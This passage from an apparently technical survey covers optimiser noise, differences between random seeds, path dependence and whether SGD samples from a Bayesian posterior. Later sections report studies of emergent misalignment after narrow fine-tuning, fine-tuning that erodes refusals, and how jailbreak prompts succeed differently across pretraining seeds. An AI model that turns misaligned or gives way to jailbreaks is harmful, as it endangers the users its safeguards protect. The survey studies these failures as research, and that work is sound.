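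This seems to contradict Cattaneo and colleagues' finding that Adam favours steep regions at its usual settings. But they studied full-batch training over a shorter period, while Li, Wen and Lyu studied the slow effect of noise after the loss is low, so both effects could occur in the same run. Li, Wen and Lyu's theorem leaves out weight decay, so it doesn't cover AdamW. It also requires $1 - \beta_2$ to shrink in proportion to $\eta^2$. With $\beta_2 = 0.999$ and $\eta = 0.001$, $1 - \beta_2$ is a thousand times larger than $\eta^2$, so these settings are some way from the case the theorem describes most directly.

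### Stochastic collapse

Noise can also remove parts of a network. *Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin and colleagues, 2023) studies sets of parameters that SGD cannot leave once it enters them, whatever minibatches it draws. For example, if all the weights into and out of a neuron are zero and the activation function is zero at zero, the gradients of those weights are zero and the neuron stays inactive. Similarly, two neurons in the same layer with identical weights receive identical updates, so they stay identical. In both cases the network behaves like a smaller one.

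Noise can attract the weights to such sets even when the loss pushes them away. A quantity that gains 50 per cent and then loses 50 per cent ends at 75 per cent of its original value, although the average percentage change is zero. Noise proportional to the distance from a set shrinks that distance in the same way.

In Model B, the point $(0, 0)$ is such a set. Near it, one step with label noise multiplies $u + v$ by about $1 + \eta(1 + \varepsilon)$. The average logarithm of this factor is roughly $\eta - \eta^2\sigma^2/2$ when $\eta$ and $\eta\sigma$ are small, so the weights tend to shrink towards zero if $\eta\sigma^2$ is greater than 2. At $\eta = 0.1$ this requires label noise with a standard deviation of about 4.5, far more than the correct target of 1, so the noise in the network with $\sigma = 0.5$ is too weak to make it collapse. Chen and colleagues derived a similar condition for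 a single neuron with a smooth activation function. The neuron collapses if the noise is strong enough compared with the relationship between input and output in the data.

They looked for collapse in two image networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-18. After training, many layers contained large groups of neurons with nearly identical incoming and outgoing weights. Larger learning rates usually left fewer distinct neurons. In another experiment, they kept the learning rate at 0.1 for different lengths of time before lowering it to 0.01. A longer first phase led to higher final accuracy and fewer distinct neurons, even though training loss and test accuracy had stopped improving early in that phase.

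The proposed explanation is that strong noise suppresses weak patterns in the data, many of which are accidental. When the learning rate drops, the patterns that were suppressed most start close to zero and take a long time to grow back. This fits the experiments, but the evidence that noise is the cause is incomplete. A smaller batch also increases the noise, so it should have the same effect as a larger learning rate, yet changing the batch size affected the number of distinct neurons in a complicated way. Large steps also have effects besides increasing the noise.

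### The dispute over whether noise matters

The strongest practical evidence against a special role for noise comes from training without it. *Stochastic Training Is Not Necessary for Generalization* (Geiping et al., 2022) trained networks using full-batch gradient descent with an explicit penalty on large gradients. According to Chen and colleagues, this matched the performance of SGD. The penalty was modelled on the one that SGD with finite steps applies implicitly. The experiment therefore shows that engineers can replace the noise, but the noise may still penalise large gradients in ordinary training. Equal accuracy also doesn't imply that the two methods learned the same function.

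In *Beyond Implicit Bias*, Vyas and colleagues (2024) propose that when a network sees each training example only once, noisy training follows the same path as training with little noise, but with random deviations that raise the loss. They call this shared path the golden path. If so, reducing the noise should bring the network back to it. According to Corlouer and colleagues, experiments with convolutional networks and transformers supported this, since runs that switched from high to low noise reached the same solution as runs with low noise throughout. Paquette and colleagues (2022) proved a result of this kind for convex quadratic losses in high dimensions.

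The results on sparsity in diagonal networks support the other side. Li, Wang and Arora's theorem depends on label noise, but Corlouer and colleagues also cite a proof by Pesme and colleagues (2021) that SGD's noise leads to sparser solutions than gradient flow in these networks.

Corlouer and colleagues' own results are closer to those of Vyas and colleagues. They studied deep linear networks, which multiply several weight matrices together and so can only compute linear functions. The network has to learn a fixed target matrix, which we can split into independent patterns, or modes, each with a strength $s$. In a two-layer network with small, balanced starting weights, the learned strength $c$ of a mode follows gradient flow as

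$$\frac{dc}{dt} = 2(s - c)\,c$$

A mode grows slowly at first, then quickly, then levels off at $s$. Stronger modes grow sooner. If every mode starts at 0.01, one with strength 2 is half learned at time 1.3 and one with strength 1 at time 2.3. The loss therefore falls in stages, with plateaus between them.

Noise adds a random term to this equation. Without label noise, the term's variance is proportional to $(s - c)^2 c^2$, which is largest when the mode is half learned and zero when it is fully learned. In the experiments, SGD took longer than gradient descent but still learned the modes in order of strength. It also reached the same final result, because the noise disappears once the network has learned the target. With label noise, the learned strengths kept fluctuating around values close to the correct ones. The exact formulas assume that the layers stay balanced and the modes don't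 mix, but the order of learning was the same in experiments where these assumptions held only approximately.

The results disagree partly because the data determine the learned function in one setting but not in the other. Corlouer and colleagues draw unlimited fresh inputs that vary in every direction, so only one linear function minimises the loss. As in Model B, noise can change the weights and the timing but not the function the network finally learns. The results on diagonal networks use fewer examples than weights, so many functions fit the data and a drift between minimisers can change predictions.

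The slow drift also depends on the noise persisting. If the network can fit all its training data, minibatch noise fades as training approaches a solution, and the drift stops. Label noise prevents this. Blanc and colleagues point out that label noise is equivalent to giving the network two copies of each example with different labels, and they suggest that ordinary data that are hard to fit could have a similar effect. Text is hard to fit in this way because the same words can have different continuations. But the drift also takes many steps, and training that uses each example once may end while the loss is still falling. A large effect is more likely when a model is trained at a high learning rate for many passes over a small dataset with inconsistent labels.

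## Random initialisation and differences between training runs

The update rule, the step size and the noise determine how the weights move from a given starting point. The random seed sets that starting point and the order of the data, so training the same network with two seeds can produce two different models. The difference often hardly matters, but sometimes two models score the same on the usual test and behave very differently on unfamiliar inputs.

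### How the start decides the end in Models A and B

If Model A starts with weights $(0, 1)$, its error $2w_1 + w_2 - 1$ is zero, so gradient descent never changes the weights, and the model predicts 1 on the new input $(0, 1)$. If the weights start at zero, the trained model predicts 0.2 on the same input.

For any other start, every step is a multiple of $(2, 1)$, which leaves $w_1 - 2w_2$ unchanged. If $c$ is the starting value of that quantity, gradient descent ends at

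$$\left(\frac{2 + c}{5},\; \frac{1 - 2c}{5}\right)$$

Suppose the program draws both starting weights from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $s$. Across seeds, the trained models all fit the training example exactly, but their predictions on $(0, 1)$ have mean 0.2 and standard deviation $0.89s$. With $s = 0.1$, about two thirds of the seeds predict between 0.11 and 0.29. With $s = 1$, about two thirds predict between $-0.69$ and 1.09.

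Adam doesn't reduce this spread, because it conserves $w_1 - w_2$ instead. Its predictions have standard deviation $0.94s$. AdamW's weight decay does remove the spread, but slowly.

In Model B, the start decides which branch of the curve $uv = 1$ the weights reach. Adding the two equations of gradient flow gives

$$\frac{d(u + v)}{dt} = (1 - uv)(u + v)$$

so $u + v$ never changes sign. If both weights start positive, they end on the positive branch, and if both start negative, they end on the negative one. If their signs differ, the larger weight decides. With a symmetric random start, half of all seeds end on each branch, but every run learns the same function.

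At the boundary between the two cases, a tiny change in the starting weights changes where gradient flow ends. From $(1, -1)$, it moves the weights towards $(0, 0)$, where the gradient is zero but the loss is still 0.5. From $(1.001, -1)$, it ends near $(1, 1)$, and from $(0.999, -1)$, near $(-1, -1)$.

### Path dependence

In a 2022 post, *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, Vivek Hebbar and Evan Hubinger define path dependence as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of the training process. They divide it into eight properties:

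| Property | What it means when path dependence is high |
|---|---|
| Variance across runs | Different seeds give models that behave differently |
| Sensitivity to the setup | Small changes to the training procedure change the final model |
| Distinct clusters | Models fall into a few separate types instead of along a spectrum |
| Stability of clusters | A model stays in its type once training has put it there |
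| Predictive power of the mid-training model | Inspecting a half-trained model shows how the finished one will turn out |
| Sensitivity to early interventions | Changes made early in training have lasting effects |
| Survival of circuits | Parts of the network that learn a computation early keep performing it |
| No closed-form bias | To predict the result, one must work through the order of learning |

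Hebbar and Hubinger suspect that the eight properties occur together, but offer no proof. They are interested in these properties for safety reasons. For example, if the properties hold, checks on a half-trained model remain informative about the finished one.

The toy models show that differences between training runs need not depend on the order of the training steps or affect behaviour. Model A's runs vary along a spectrum, but a simple formula gives each run's end point from its starting point, whatever the order of the steps. Model B's runs fall into two stable clusters, but they all behave the same way.

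### When training erases the initial scale

In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) measured how much the overall size of the initial random weights affects the finished network. They trained ResNet-9, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10 at 25 initial scales from 0.1 to 2.5 times the baseline, with five optimisers, five batch sizes and ten seeds for each combination. These runs lasted 300 epochs, or passes through the data, with a learning rate that started at 0.001 and decayed. From each run they took the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. They measured "initialization memory" as the gap in average test accuracy between the best and worst scales.

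With plain SGD and a batch size of 128, test accuracy fell from 85.0 per cent at the smallest scale to 58.6 per cent at the largest, a gap of 26.5 percentage points before rounding. Training accuracy was above 99.5 per cent throughout. The gap was 4.3 points for Adam, 4.7 for AdamW and 4.0 for Muon. With a batch size of 16, the gap was 22.8 points for SGD and 1.6 for Adam.

Training with SGD for 5,000 epochs left its gap almost unchanged, so undertraining alone did not explain it. A higher learning rate or stronger regularisation reduced the gap. With a learning rate of 0.01 and an $L_2$ penalty of 0.01, it was 0.3 points at both batch sizes. Under a well-tuned recipe with momentum, weight decay and a learning rate of 0.1, the gap disappeared and test accuracy reached 94.2 per cent.

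Das and colleagues explain this with a two-weight network that is essentially Model B. How much of the starting imbalance $u^2 - v^2$ survives depends on the training method. Finite steps and minibatch noise change it only at order $\eta^2$ per step. An $L_2$ penalty of strength $\lambda$ shrinks the imbalance by a fraction of order $\eta\lambda$ per step, and adaptive methods change it at order $\eta$. The relevant measure of training time is therefore the accumulated size of these effects. For SGD it is

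$$\mathcal{T}_{\mathrm{SGD}} = \frac{1}{b} \sum_k \eta_k^2$$

where $b$ is the batch size and $\eta_k$ the learning rate at step $k$. Ignoring the decay of the learning rate, we can compare this quantity with the measured gaps for SGD without an added penalty:

| Batch size | Learning rate | Epochs | Accumulated effect | Accuracy gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.001 | 300 | 0.0007 | 26.5 |
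| 128 | 0.001 | 5,000 | 0.012 | about 26 |
| 16 | 0.001 | 300 | 0.047 | 22.8 |
| 128 | 0.01 | 300 | 0.073 | 23.8 |
| 16 | 0.01 | 300 | 4.7 | 9.7 |
| 128 | 0.1 | 300 | 7.3 | 8.1 |
| 16 | 0.1 | 300 | 470 | 4.5 |

The formula puts the runs in nearly the right order and explains why 5,000 epochs made so little difference. It doesn't explain the remaining 4.5-point gap in the last row.

The explanation for Adam is weaker, because changing the imbalance does not necessarily erase the influence of the starting point. In Model B, sign descent from $(2, 0.1)$ raises the imbalance from 3.99 to 5.24 but conserves $u - v$, so the end point still depends on the start.

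Batch normalisation, which these ResNets use, may explain part of the contrast. It rescales a layer's output to a standard size, so making the layer's weights 25 times larger leaves the output unchanged but makes the gradient 25 times smaller. Relative to the weights, an SGD step becomes 625 times smaller and an Adam step 25 times smaller. When Das and colleagues replaced batch normalisation with another kind of normalisation, SGD's gap shrank but didn't disappear.

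The study varies only the initial scale, which engineers normally fix. Two runs with different seeds start from different weights even at the same scale, and they can still differ after training has erased the effect of the scale.

### Same accuracy, different behaviour

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, 100 times from the same pretrained weights to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Only the starting weights of the final classification layer and the order of the training examples varied between runs. On the standard test, MNLI, all 100 models scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent, and two models typically gave the same answer on 93.1 per cent of examples.

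They then tested the models on HANS, which is designed to detect reliance on shortcuts. In one part, a model must decide, for example, whether "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor". A model that only checks whether the same words appear will wrongly answer yes. The models' accuracy on this part ranged from 0 to 66.2 per cent, a variation that the standard test did not reveal. However, the models were reasonably consistent in five of the six main categories of HANS, so the seed strongly affected performance on only some kinds of unfamiliar input.

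*On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) gives evidence that much of the variation between runs is harmless. It separates variation in accuracy on a particular test set from variation in accuracy on unlimited similar data. Two models that make different mistakes can have the same error rate on unlimited data, but one can still score higher on a finite test set by chance.

In one of the study's experiments, two sizes of BERT were each fine-tuned 1,000 times to recognise paraphrases. The smaller model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points on the test set, but an estimated deviation of only 0.21 points on unlimited test data. Choosing the best 15 per cent of its seeds on the validation set improved average test accuracy by just 0.09 points. For the larger model, the deviation was 2.24 points on the test set and an estimated 2.08 on unlimited test data, so some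 of its runs really were better than others.

The result for the smaller model doesn't conflict with McCoy and colleagues' finding. It concerns average accuracy on data like the training data, and their 100 models were also nearly equal on such data. Variation that is harmless by this measure can still include large differences on other inputs.

The variation can also affect performance on familiar data. *The FID Lottery* (2026) trained an image generator with 25 different seeds and scored the realism of its output. The scores varied more between training seeds than between repeated samples from one trained model.

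### Seeds in language-model pretraining

The BERT experiments all start from the same pretrained network. *PolyPythias* varied the seed from the beginning of pretraining, and in most respects its 50 runs developed similarly. For a given model size, accuracy on multiple-choice tests was usually close across seeds. The exceptions were two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters, in which the training loss spiked and accuracy dropped.

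Agreement on individual questions was lower. The study measured it with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa between the original run and runs with other seeds reached about 0.7 after a thousand training steps, then fell to about 0.5 and stayed there. The early peak probably occurred because, as the researchers suspect, all the models began by choosing the same wrong answers.

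*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* found that next-token predictions from models trained with different seeds first became more alike, then moved apart, and later slowly converged again. Larger models reconverged faster, while the smallest never reconverged. This suggests that scale may reduce the average difference between seeds, but the largest model tested had only 410 million parameters. Models that agree on average on ordinary text could also still disagree on rare inputs, as the BERT models did.

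### Clusters and low-loss lines

To find out whether different runs reach separate solutions, researchers often examine the straight line between their weights. The loss barrier between two trained networks $w$ and $w'$ is the largest excess of the loss along that line over a weighted average of the losses at its ends:

$$\max_{0 \le \alpha \le 1} \Big[ L\big(\alpha w + (1-\alpha) w'\big) - \alpha L(w) - (1-\alpha) L(w') \Big]$$

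If the barrier is close to zero, the networks have linear mode connectivity, and engineers can average their weights without losing much performance.

The presence or absence of a barrier does not by itself show whether two networks behave alike. In Model B, the line from $(1, 1)$ to $(-1, -1)$ passes through $(0, 0)$, giving a barrier of 0.5 between two identical functions. In Model A, every straight line between two solutions has zero loss, but the solutions make different predictions.

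In fine-tuned language models, however, loss barriers sometimes separate models that behave differently. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) studied text classifiers trained on three tasks and found that the models for each task formed clusters, with low loss along the straight lines between models in the same cluster and barriers between clusters. On MNLI, one cluster behaved on unfamiliar data as if word order didn't matter, and another relied on rules of thumb about syntax. As *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) recounts, grouping McCoy and colleagues' 100 models by these barriers gives almost the same groups as sorting them by their scores on the hardest part of HANS.

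Networks trained from scratch can also form clusters. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained many small models on addition and tested them on longer numbers. At many model sizes, the seeds split into a group that did well and a group that did poorly, so hardly any model scored near the average.

The architecture affects how much training runs differ. *Twin Studies of Factors in OOD Generalization* used training data that fit two rules, one based on counting symbols and the other on hierarchical structure. LSTMs, an older type of network for processing sequences, consistently learned the hierarchical rule. Transformers learned different rules depending on the seed and training settings.

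### How small perturbations grow

In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) investigated when training runs separate. They trained a network up to a chosen step, copied it, and changed the copy's weights very slightly. They then trained both networks on the same minibatches in the same order, with all other randomness removed, so any difference between them must come from the change to the weights. At the end of training, they measured the barrier between the two networks.

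For a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10 with SGD, changing a single weight at the start was enough to produce a large barrier. The same perturbations had much less effect after only 0.5 per cent of training. Halfway through, perturbations had to be about a tenth the size of the initial weights to produce a barrier. This supports the idea of stable clusters, because after a brief early period a small perturbation no longer moves the network to a different region.

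Some barriers could arise because the two copies arrange the same neurons in a different order. Kwok and colleagues tried to match the neurons before measuring, but this did not lower the barriers. Copies with larger barriers also had less similar internal representations. Both results suggest that the networks had learned different functions, though a better matching method might still find a path between them.

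In Model B, $u + v$ grows exponentially near $(0, 0)$, so runs that start close together can end on opposite branches. Exponential growth doesn't explain the ResNet results, because neither the distance between the two copies nor the barrier grew exponentially during training.

A longer warm-up (the initial period when the learning rate rises gradually), larger batches, and a wider, shallower network each made training less sensitive to perturbations, while Adam made it more sensitive. Das and colleagues found that Adam can remove the effect of the initial scale on average accuracy, but two Adam runs with nearly identical starts can still reach different solutions.

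Fine-tuning usually tolerates much larger perturbations than training from scratch, since the starting network has already learned a great deal. But a 2023 post, *Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning*, argues that fine-tuning the largest language models is path dependent, because small models give more consistent results when they are pretrained close to convergence, and pretraining of the largest models stops far short of that. However, Kwok and colleagues found that more pretraining can also make fine-tuning less stable. In two of the tasks they tried with BERT, the checkpoint with the most pretraining had the largest barriers, and the language model OLMo showed a similar trend.

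### Persistence of early learning

Even when runs separate early, their final behaviour may be hard to predict until late in training. *PolyPythias* used summary statistics of the weights, such as their average size and variance, to try to predict final accuracy. In the two runs that failed at 410 million parameters, these statistics became unusual long before accuracy dropped. But reliable predictions of final accuracy required at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps.

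Researchers have less evidence about circuits, the parts of a network that carry out particular computations. Earlier studies cited in *PolyPythias* found that several kinds of circuit appear in Pythia models after 2 to 10 billion tokens of training, regardless of model size. This regularity counts against strong path dependence, at least for basic abilities, but it doesn't show whether a circuit that forms early still does the same job at the end of training. Researchers would have to follow individual circuits through several runs and interfere with some of them to find out.

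### Emergent misalignment across seeds

Some recent experiments measure how the seed affects behaviour relevant to safety. One example is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a language model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) tested 12 open models with between 8 and 671 billion parameters, using several seeds and more than a million responses. It reproduced the original finding in GPT-4o, but only 2 of the 12 open models became misaligned consistently across seeds. A single fine-tuning run could therefore mislead researchers about whether a model is susceptible.

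*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that both misalignment and its reversal by further training depended strongly on seemingly minor properties of the training data. After the researchers standardised the data while preserving its meaning, the models again went through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) found less path dependence in another respect. The researchers varied the learning schedule for one narrow task to look for a solution with equally low training loss but better behaviour outside that task. They found no strong example, which suggests that different training paths often lead to similar outcomes. However, they tried only some schedules, so other solutions may exist.

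Models from different training runs may misbehave in different ways even when their misalignment rates are the same. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compared eight models fine-tuned on thirteen datasets and found such differences between models with the same overall rate. Each additional seed would require another 104 fine-tuning runs, one for each combination of model and dataset.

### Refusals and other safety behaviour

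Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken a model's safeguards, and the seed affects how much they weaken. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small language models on two ordinary instruction datasets, with five seeds for each of the four combinations. They measured the share of 440 unsafe requests that each model fulfilled. Fine-tuning substantially raised this share in all four cases. The largest spread was for a one-billion-parameter Llama model, which fulfilled between 73 and 82 per cent of the requests depending on the seed. Random sampling of the answers adds to this spread.

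*ufakzeka-1* (2026) reports larger relative differences between seeds for a 151-million-parameter Turkish model. Three models trained on identical data with different seeds failed 3, 9 and 18 of 50 trials on a test of the model's identity. If they had the same true failure rate, chance would rarely produce such a wide range. In a later version, models from three seeds resisted a wrong number stated by the user in 21 to 29 of 36 trials, a range that chance could more easily explain. Three or five runs can reveal a large spread, but they can't put a useful limit on how often a rare failure occurs.

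The largest of these seed studies, which looks at pretraining, is *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026). The researchers started with 75 models of one billion parameters, using three random seeds for each of 25 pretraining datasets. They made two safety-trained versions of each model, using the same examples in a different order, which produced 150 models. They then tested every model on 3,212 prompts designed to get around safeguards, took 20 responses to each prompt, and compared how often each model failed to refuse.

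The table shows how closely two models' failures matched from prompt to prompt, after a correction for random sampling. The first three rows use one set of pretraining data, and the last row averages over all 25 sets.

| What the two models share | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.985 |
| The same pretraining data and seed, but separate runs | 0.844 |
| The same pretraining data, but different seeds | 0.814 |
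| Neither the run nor the data | 0.779 |

Rerunning pretraining changed which prompts worked far more than reordering the safety training did. Changing the pretraining data as well made little further difference. In all 75 tests, a model's pattern of failures was enough to match it to another model from the same pretraining run, even though the two had received separate safety training. Differences that arise in pretraining can therefore persist through later stages, even when those stages use identical data.

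The choice of pretraining data accounted for an estimated 49 per cent of the variance in the overall failure rate, the pretraining run for 32 per cent and the order of safety training for 19 per cent, though these estimates are very uncertain. An automated judge missed many refusals, but when two of the researchers labelled 1,200 responses by hand, models from the same pretraining run still matched more closely than models from different runs.

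In the experiment in the table's second row, Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run twice with the same seed, starting weights and data order, but the new models were only slightly more similar than models from different seeds. Graphics processors don't always add numbers in the same order, which changes the rounding errors, and Kwok and colleagues' experiments show how tiny early differences can grow. The seed doesn't completely determine the final weights on such hardware, so the parameter distribution $p(w, t)$ has to include variation from the hardware as well as from the seed.

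## The distribution of trained parameters compared with a Bayesian posterior

If trained networks were distributed like samples from a Bayesian posterior, we could calculate how likely each kind of solution is without simulating training. Otherwise, it seems that we can predict the result of a training run only by following it step by step, because the starting weights, the order of the data, the step size and the noise all affect where it ends. SGD samples from a posterior under some narrow conditions, but neural networks usually violate them.

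### Why a match would be useful

A Bayesian calculation starts from a prior $\varphi(w)$, a distribution over parameters chosen before seeing the data, and reweights it by how well each setting explains the $n$ training examples. If $L(w)$ is the average negative log-probability of the correct answers, the result is

$$p_\beta(w) \propto \varphi(w)\, e^{-n\beta L(w)}$$

This is the ordinary posterior when $\beta = 1$ and a tempered posterior otherwise. A smaller $\beta$ (a higher temperature) spreads the distribution more widely.

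This formula contains no starting point, learning-rate schedule or order of examples. If training sampled from it, there would be no path dependence, because the relative probability of two groups of solutions would be a ratio of two integrals, which the details of a run could affect only through $\beta$.

Langevin training adds artificial Gaussian noise of equal strength in every direction to each gradient step. With small steps and enough time, it comes close to sampling from the posterior. *A unified theory of feature learning in RNNs and DNNs* (2026) uses this connection to describe Bayesian inference and Langevin training with a single set of equations, but notes that minibatch noise has more structure than the artificial noise.

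The distribution of Model A's trained weights matches a posterior exactly, for a different reason. Suppose the prior for each weight is a Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation $s$, and the training example has a negligible error in its target. The posterior is then the prior restricted to the line $2w_1 + w_2 = 1$, and its predictions on the new input $(0, 1)$ have mean 0.2 and standard deviation $0.89s$. Gradient descent from starting weights drawn from the same Gaussian gives exactly this distribution, because it moves the weights straight to the nearest point on the line. All the randomness comes from the starting weights, so the match doesn't require minibatch noise.

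Adam breaks the match even here. From the same random starts, its predictions have mean 0.33 and standard deviation $0.94s$.

### Conditions for SGD to sample from a posterior

In most of the literature, the randomness comes from minibatch noise instead. Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, studied SGD with a constant learning rate, which approaches a minimiser and then keeps moving around it. They wanted a cheap way to sample from a posterior, so they asked which settings would make this movement resemble one. Their analysis makes four assumptions:

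- The minibatch noise is Gaussian.
- Its covariance $C$ is the same everywhere in the region the weights visit.
- The steps are small enough for a stochastic differential equation to describe the path.
- The weights stay where the loss is approximately quadratic, and the Hessian $H$ has only positive eigenvalues.

The weights then have a Gaussian long-run distribution around the minimiser. If $C$ is the noise covariance for a single example and $b$ the batch size, the covariance $V$ of the weights satisfies

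$$VH + HV = \frac{\eta}{b}\, C$$

The posterior near the same minimiser has covariance $H^{-1}/n$. The two covariances agree when the noise has the same variance $c$ in every direction and the learning rate is $\eta = 2b/(nc)$. For $n = 50{,}000$ examples, batch size $b = 100$ and $c = 1$, this learning rate is 0.004.

When the noise differs between directions, a single learning rate can usually give only an approximate match. Mandt and colleagues proved that the learning rate giving the closest match, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, comes from the same formula with the average noise variance in place of $c$. An exact match requires multiplying each gradient by a matrix proportional to $C^{-1}$, which gives smaller steps in noisier directions. Momentum changes only the scale of the long-run distribution. In tests on linear and logistic regression, the weights spread out much as the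 formula predicted.

Large networks violate the fourth assumption, because their minimisers have many degenerate directions. $C$ is also built from fewer gradients than there are parameters, so it can't have full rank and $C^{-1}$ doesn't exist. The early phase of training, when SGD is still approaching a minimiser, can determine which minimiser a run reaches, but Mandt and colleagues write that little can be said about this phase in general.

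Researchers still use the approximation. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) treats SGD's equilibrium as a tempered posterior, assuming small steps, batches much smaller than the dataset and a noise covariance that varies slowly with the weights.

### How the match fails in a quadratic basin

Even when every direction is curved, uneven noise can spoil the match. Take one eigenvector of the Hessian, with curvature $h_i$, and let $C_i$ now be the variance of the minibatch gradient along it. If $x_t$ is the distance from the minimiser and $\xi_t$ the noise, one step of SGD gives

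$$x_{t+1} = (1 - \eta h_i)\, x_t - \eta\, \xi_t$$

In the long run the variance $V_i$ of $x$ stops changing, so it satisfies $V_i = (1 - \eta h_i)^2 V_i + \eta^2 C_i$. For small $\eta h_i$ the solution is

$$V_i \approx \frac{\eta\, C_i}{2 h_i}$$

Suppose the basin has curvature 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another. The posterior's variance in a direction with curvature $h_i$ is $1/(n\beta h_i)$, so it is 100 times larger in the shallow direction for any $n$ and $\beta$.

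| Distribution | Variance at curvature 10 | Variance at curvature 0.1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior with nβ = 200 | 0.0005 | 0.05 | 1 to 100 |
| SGD, equal noise (C = 1) | 0.0005 | 0.05 | 1 to 100 |
| SGD, noise proportional to curvature (C = h) | 0.005 | 0.005 | 1 to 1 |

SGD matches a posterior when the noise is equal in both directions. If the noise is instead proportional to curvature, the steep direction has a stronger pull towards the minimiser but also more noise. These effects cancel, so SGD has the same variance in both directions, whereas the posterior has less variance in the steep one. Changing the learning rate or the temperature doesn't remove this mismatch, because either change multiplies the variances in both directions by the same factor.

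The last row is closer to real training. Training with label noise and squared error produces exactly this proportionality, and Ahmed and colleagues found that the noise in small image classifiers had a similar shape. Balsubramani (2026), in *Exact information accounting for SGD methods*, recounts the general result that SGD's steady state has an associated potential, which matches the training loss only when the noise is equally strong in all directions.

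In the formula, the variance under equal noise grows without limit as the curvature goes to zero, because the weights wander along the flat direction. If the noise is proportional to curvature, a flat direction has no noise, so the weights don't move along it.

A Bayesian posterior keeps some spread for any finite amount of data. But if a network can fit its data exactly, minibatch noise fades and SGD's distribution within a basin can shrink to a point. Corlouer and colleagues found this collapse in deep linear networks trained without label noise. With label noise, the distribution came to resemble a tempered posterior, at least for a time.

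### Degenerate minimisers and the learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, developed by Sumio Watanabe, describes posteriors of models whose minimisers are degenerate. It replaces curvature with a measure of volume. For a minimiser $w^*$, let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of nearby parameters whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum. As $\epsilon$ shrinks,

$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\, \epsilon^{\lambda} \left(\log \tfrac{1}{\epsilon}\right)^{m-1}$$

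The exponent $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient, and the whole number $m$ is the multiplicity. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) explains $\lambda$ as the number of extra bits needed to specify the parameters when the allowed error is halved. A more degenerate minimiser has a lower $\lambda$ because its low-loss region shrinks more slowly as the allowed error falls.

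With one weight and loss $w^{2k}$, the loss is below $\epsilon$ when $|w| < \epsilon^{1/(2k)}$, so $\lambda = 1/(2k)$:

| Loss | λ | Width where loss is below 0.0001 | Width where loss is below 0.00000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 1/2 | 0.02 | 0.0002 |
| w⁴ | 1/4 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| w⁶ | 1/6 | 0.43 | 0.093 |

Each direction with positive curvature contributes 1/2 to $\lambda$, and each direction along which the loss stays exactly constant contributes nothing. Every minimiser of Models A and B therefore has $\lambda = 1/2$, including the very sharp ones in Model B. Lau and colleagues proved that $\lambda$ doesn't change under a smooth, invertible change of coordinates, so it avoids the main objection to sharpness, which is that merely rescaling the weights changes it.

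The learning coefficient matters for a posterior because the probability of the region around $w^*$ is approximately proportional to

$$e^{-nL_n(w^*) - \lambda \log n}$$

where $L_n$ is the average loss on the $n$ training examples. If two minimisers have equal loss but $\lambda = 1/2$ and $\lambda = 1/4$, the odds in favour of the second grow like $n^{1/4}$. Apart from a constant, this is a factor of 10 at 10,000 examples and 100 at 100 million.

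Suppose instead that the more degenerate minimiser has a loss 0.001 higher. Ignoring constants, the posterior probability is higher near this minimiser up to about 1,900 examples, and higher near the more accurate one after that. A Bayesian learner can therefore switch from a simpler solution to a more complex one as data accumulate.

A lower $\lambda$ also means better predictions from the posterior. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives the expected excess error on new data as $\lambda/n$, but says that the theory is exact for Bayesian learning and doesn't apply directly to SGD. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes the link between this theory and the stages of SGD training as conjectural.

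We can still measure $\lambda$ for networks trained with SGD. Lau and colleagues' method samples weights near the trained ones from a tempered posterior and measures how much the loss rises on average. When they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all led to lower estimates of $\lambda$ and higher test accuracy. This suggests that training settings affect how degenerate the solution is. An ordinary posterior has no such settings, so to explain the result in Bayesian terms, we would have to treat changes in them as changes in temperature.

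### Experiments on degenerate landscapes

*Degeneracies are sticky for SGD* (2024), a post on the AI Alignment Forum, tests whether SGD goes to the most degenerate minimiser by running it on loss landscapes with one or two weights. The model is $f(x) = Q(w)\,x$, where $Q$ is a polynomial. The inputs and targets are independent Gaussians, so the best prediction is always zero. The loss averaged over all data is $Q(w)^2$, up to constants. The random targets act as label noise that persists throughout training.

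The post defines the learning coefficient with values twice as large as the usual ones. The table uses the usual definition.

| Loss | Most degenerate point | λ there | λ at the other minimisers | Where SGD ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (w + 1.8)²(w − 1.8)⁴ | w = 1.8 | 1/4 | 1/2 | Almost all runs at 1.8 |
| (w₁² + w₂²)² w₁² | (0, 0) | 1/3 | 1/2 | Slowly approaching (0, 0) |
| (w − w₀)⁶(w + w₀)⁴ | w = w₀ | 1/6 | 1/4 | At the minimiser whose basin the run started in |
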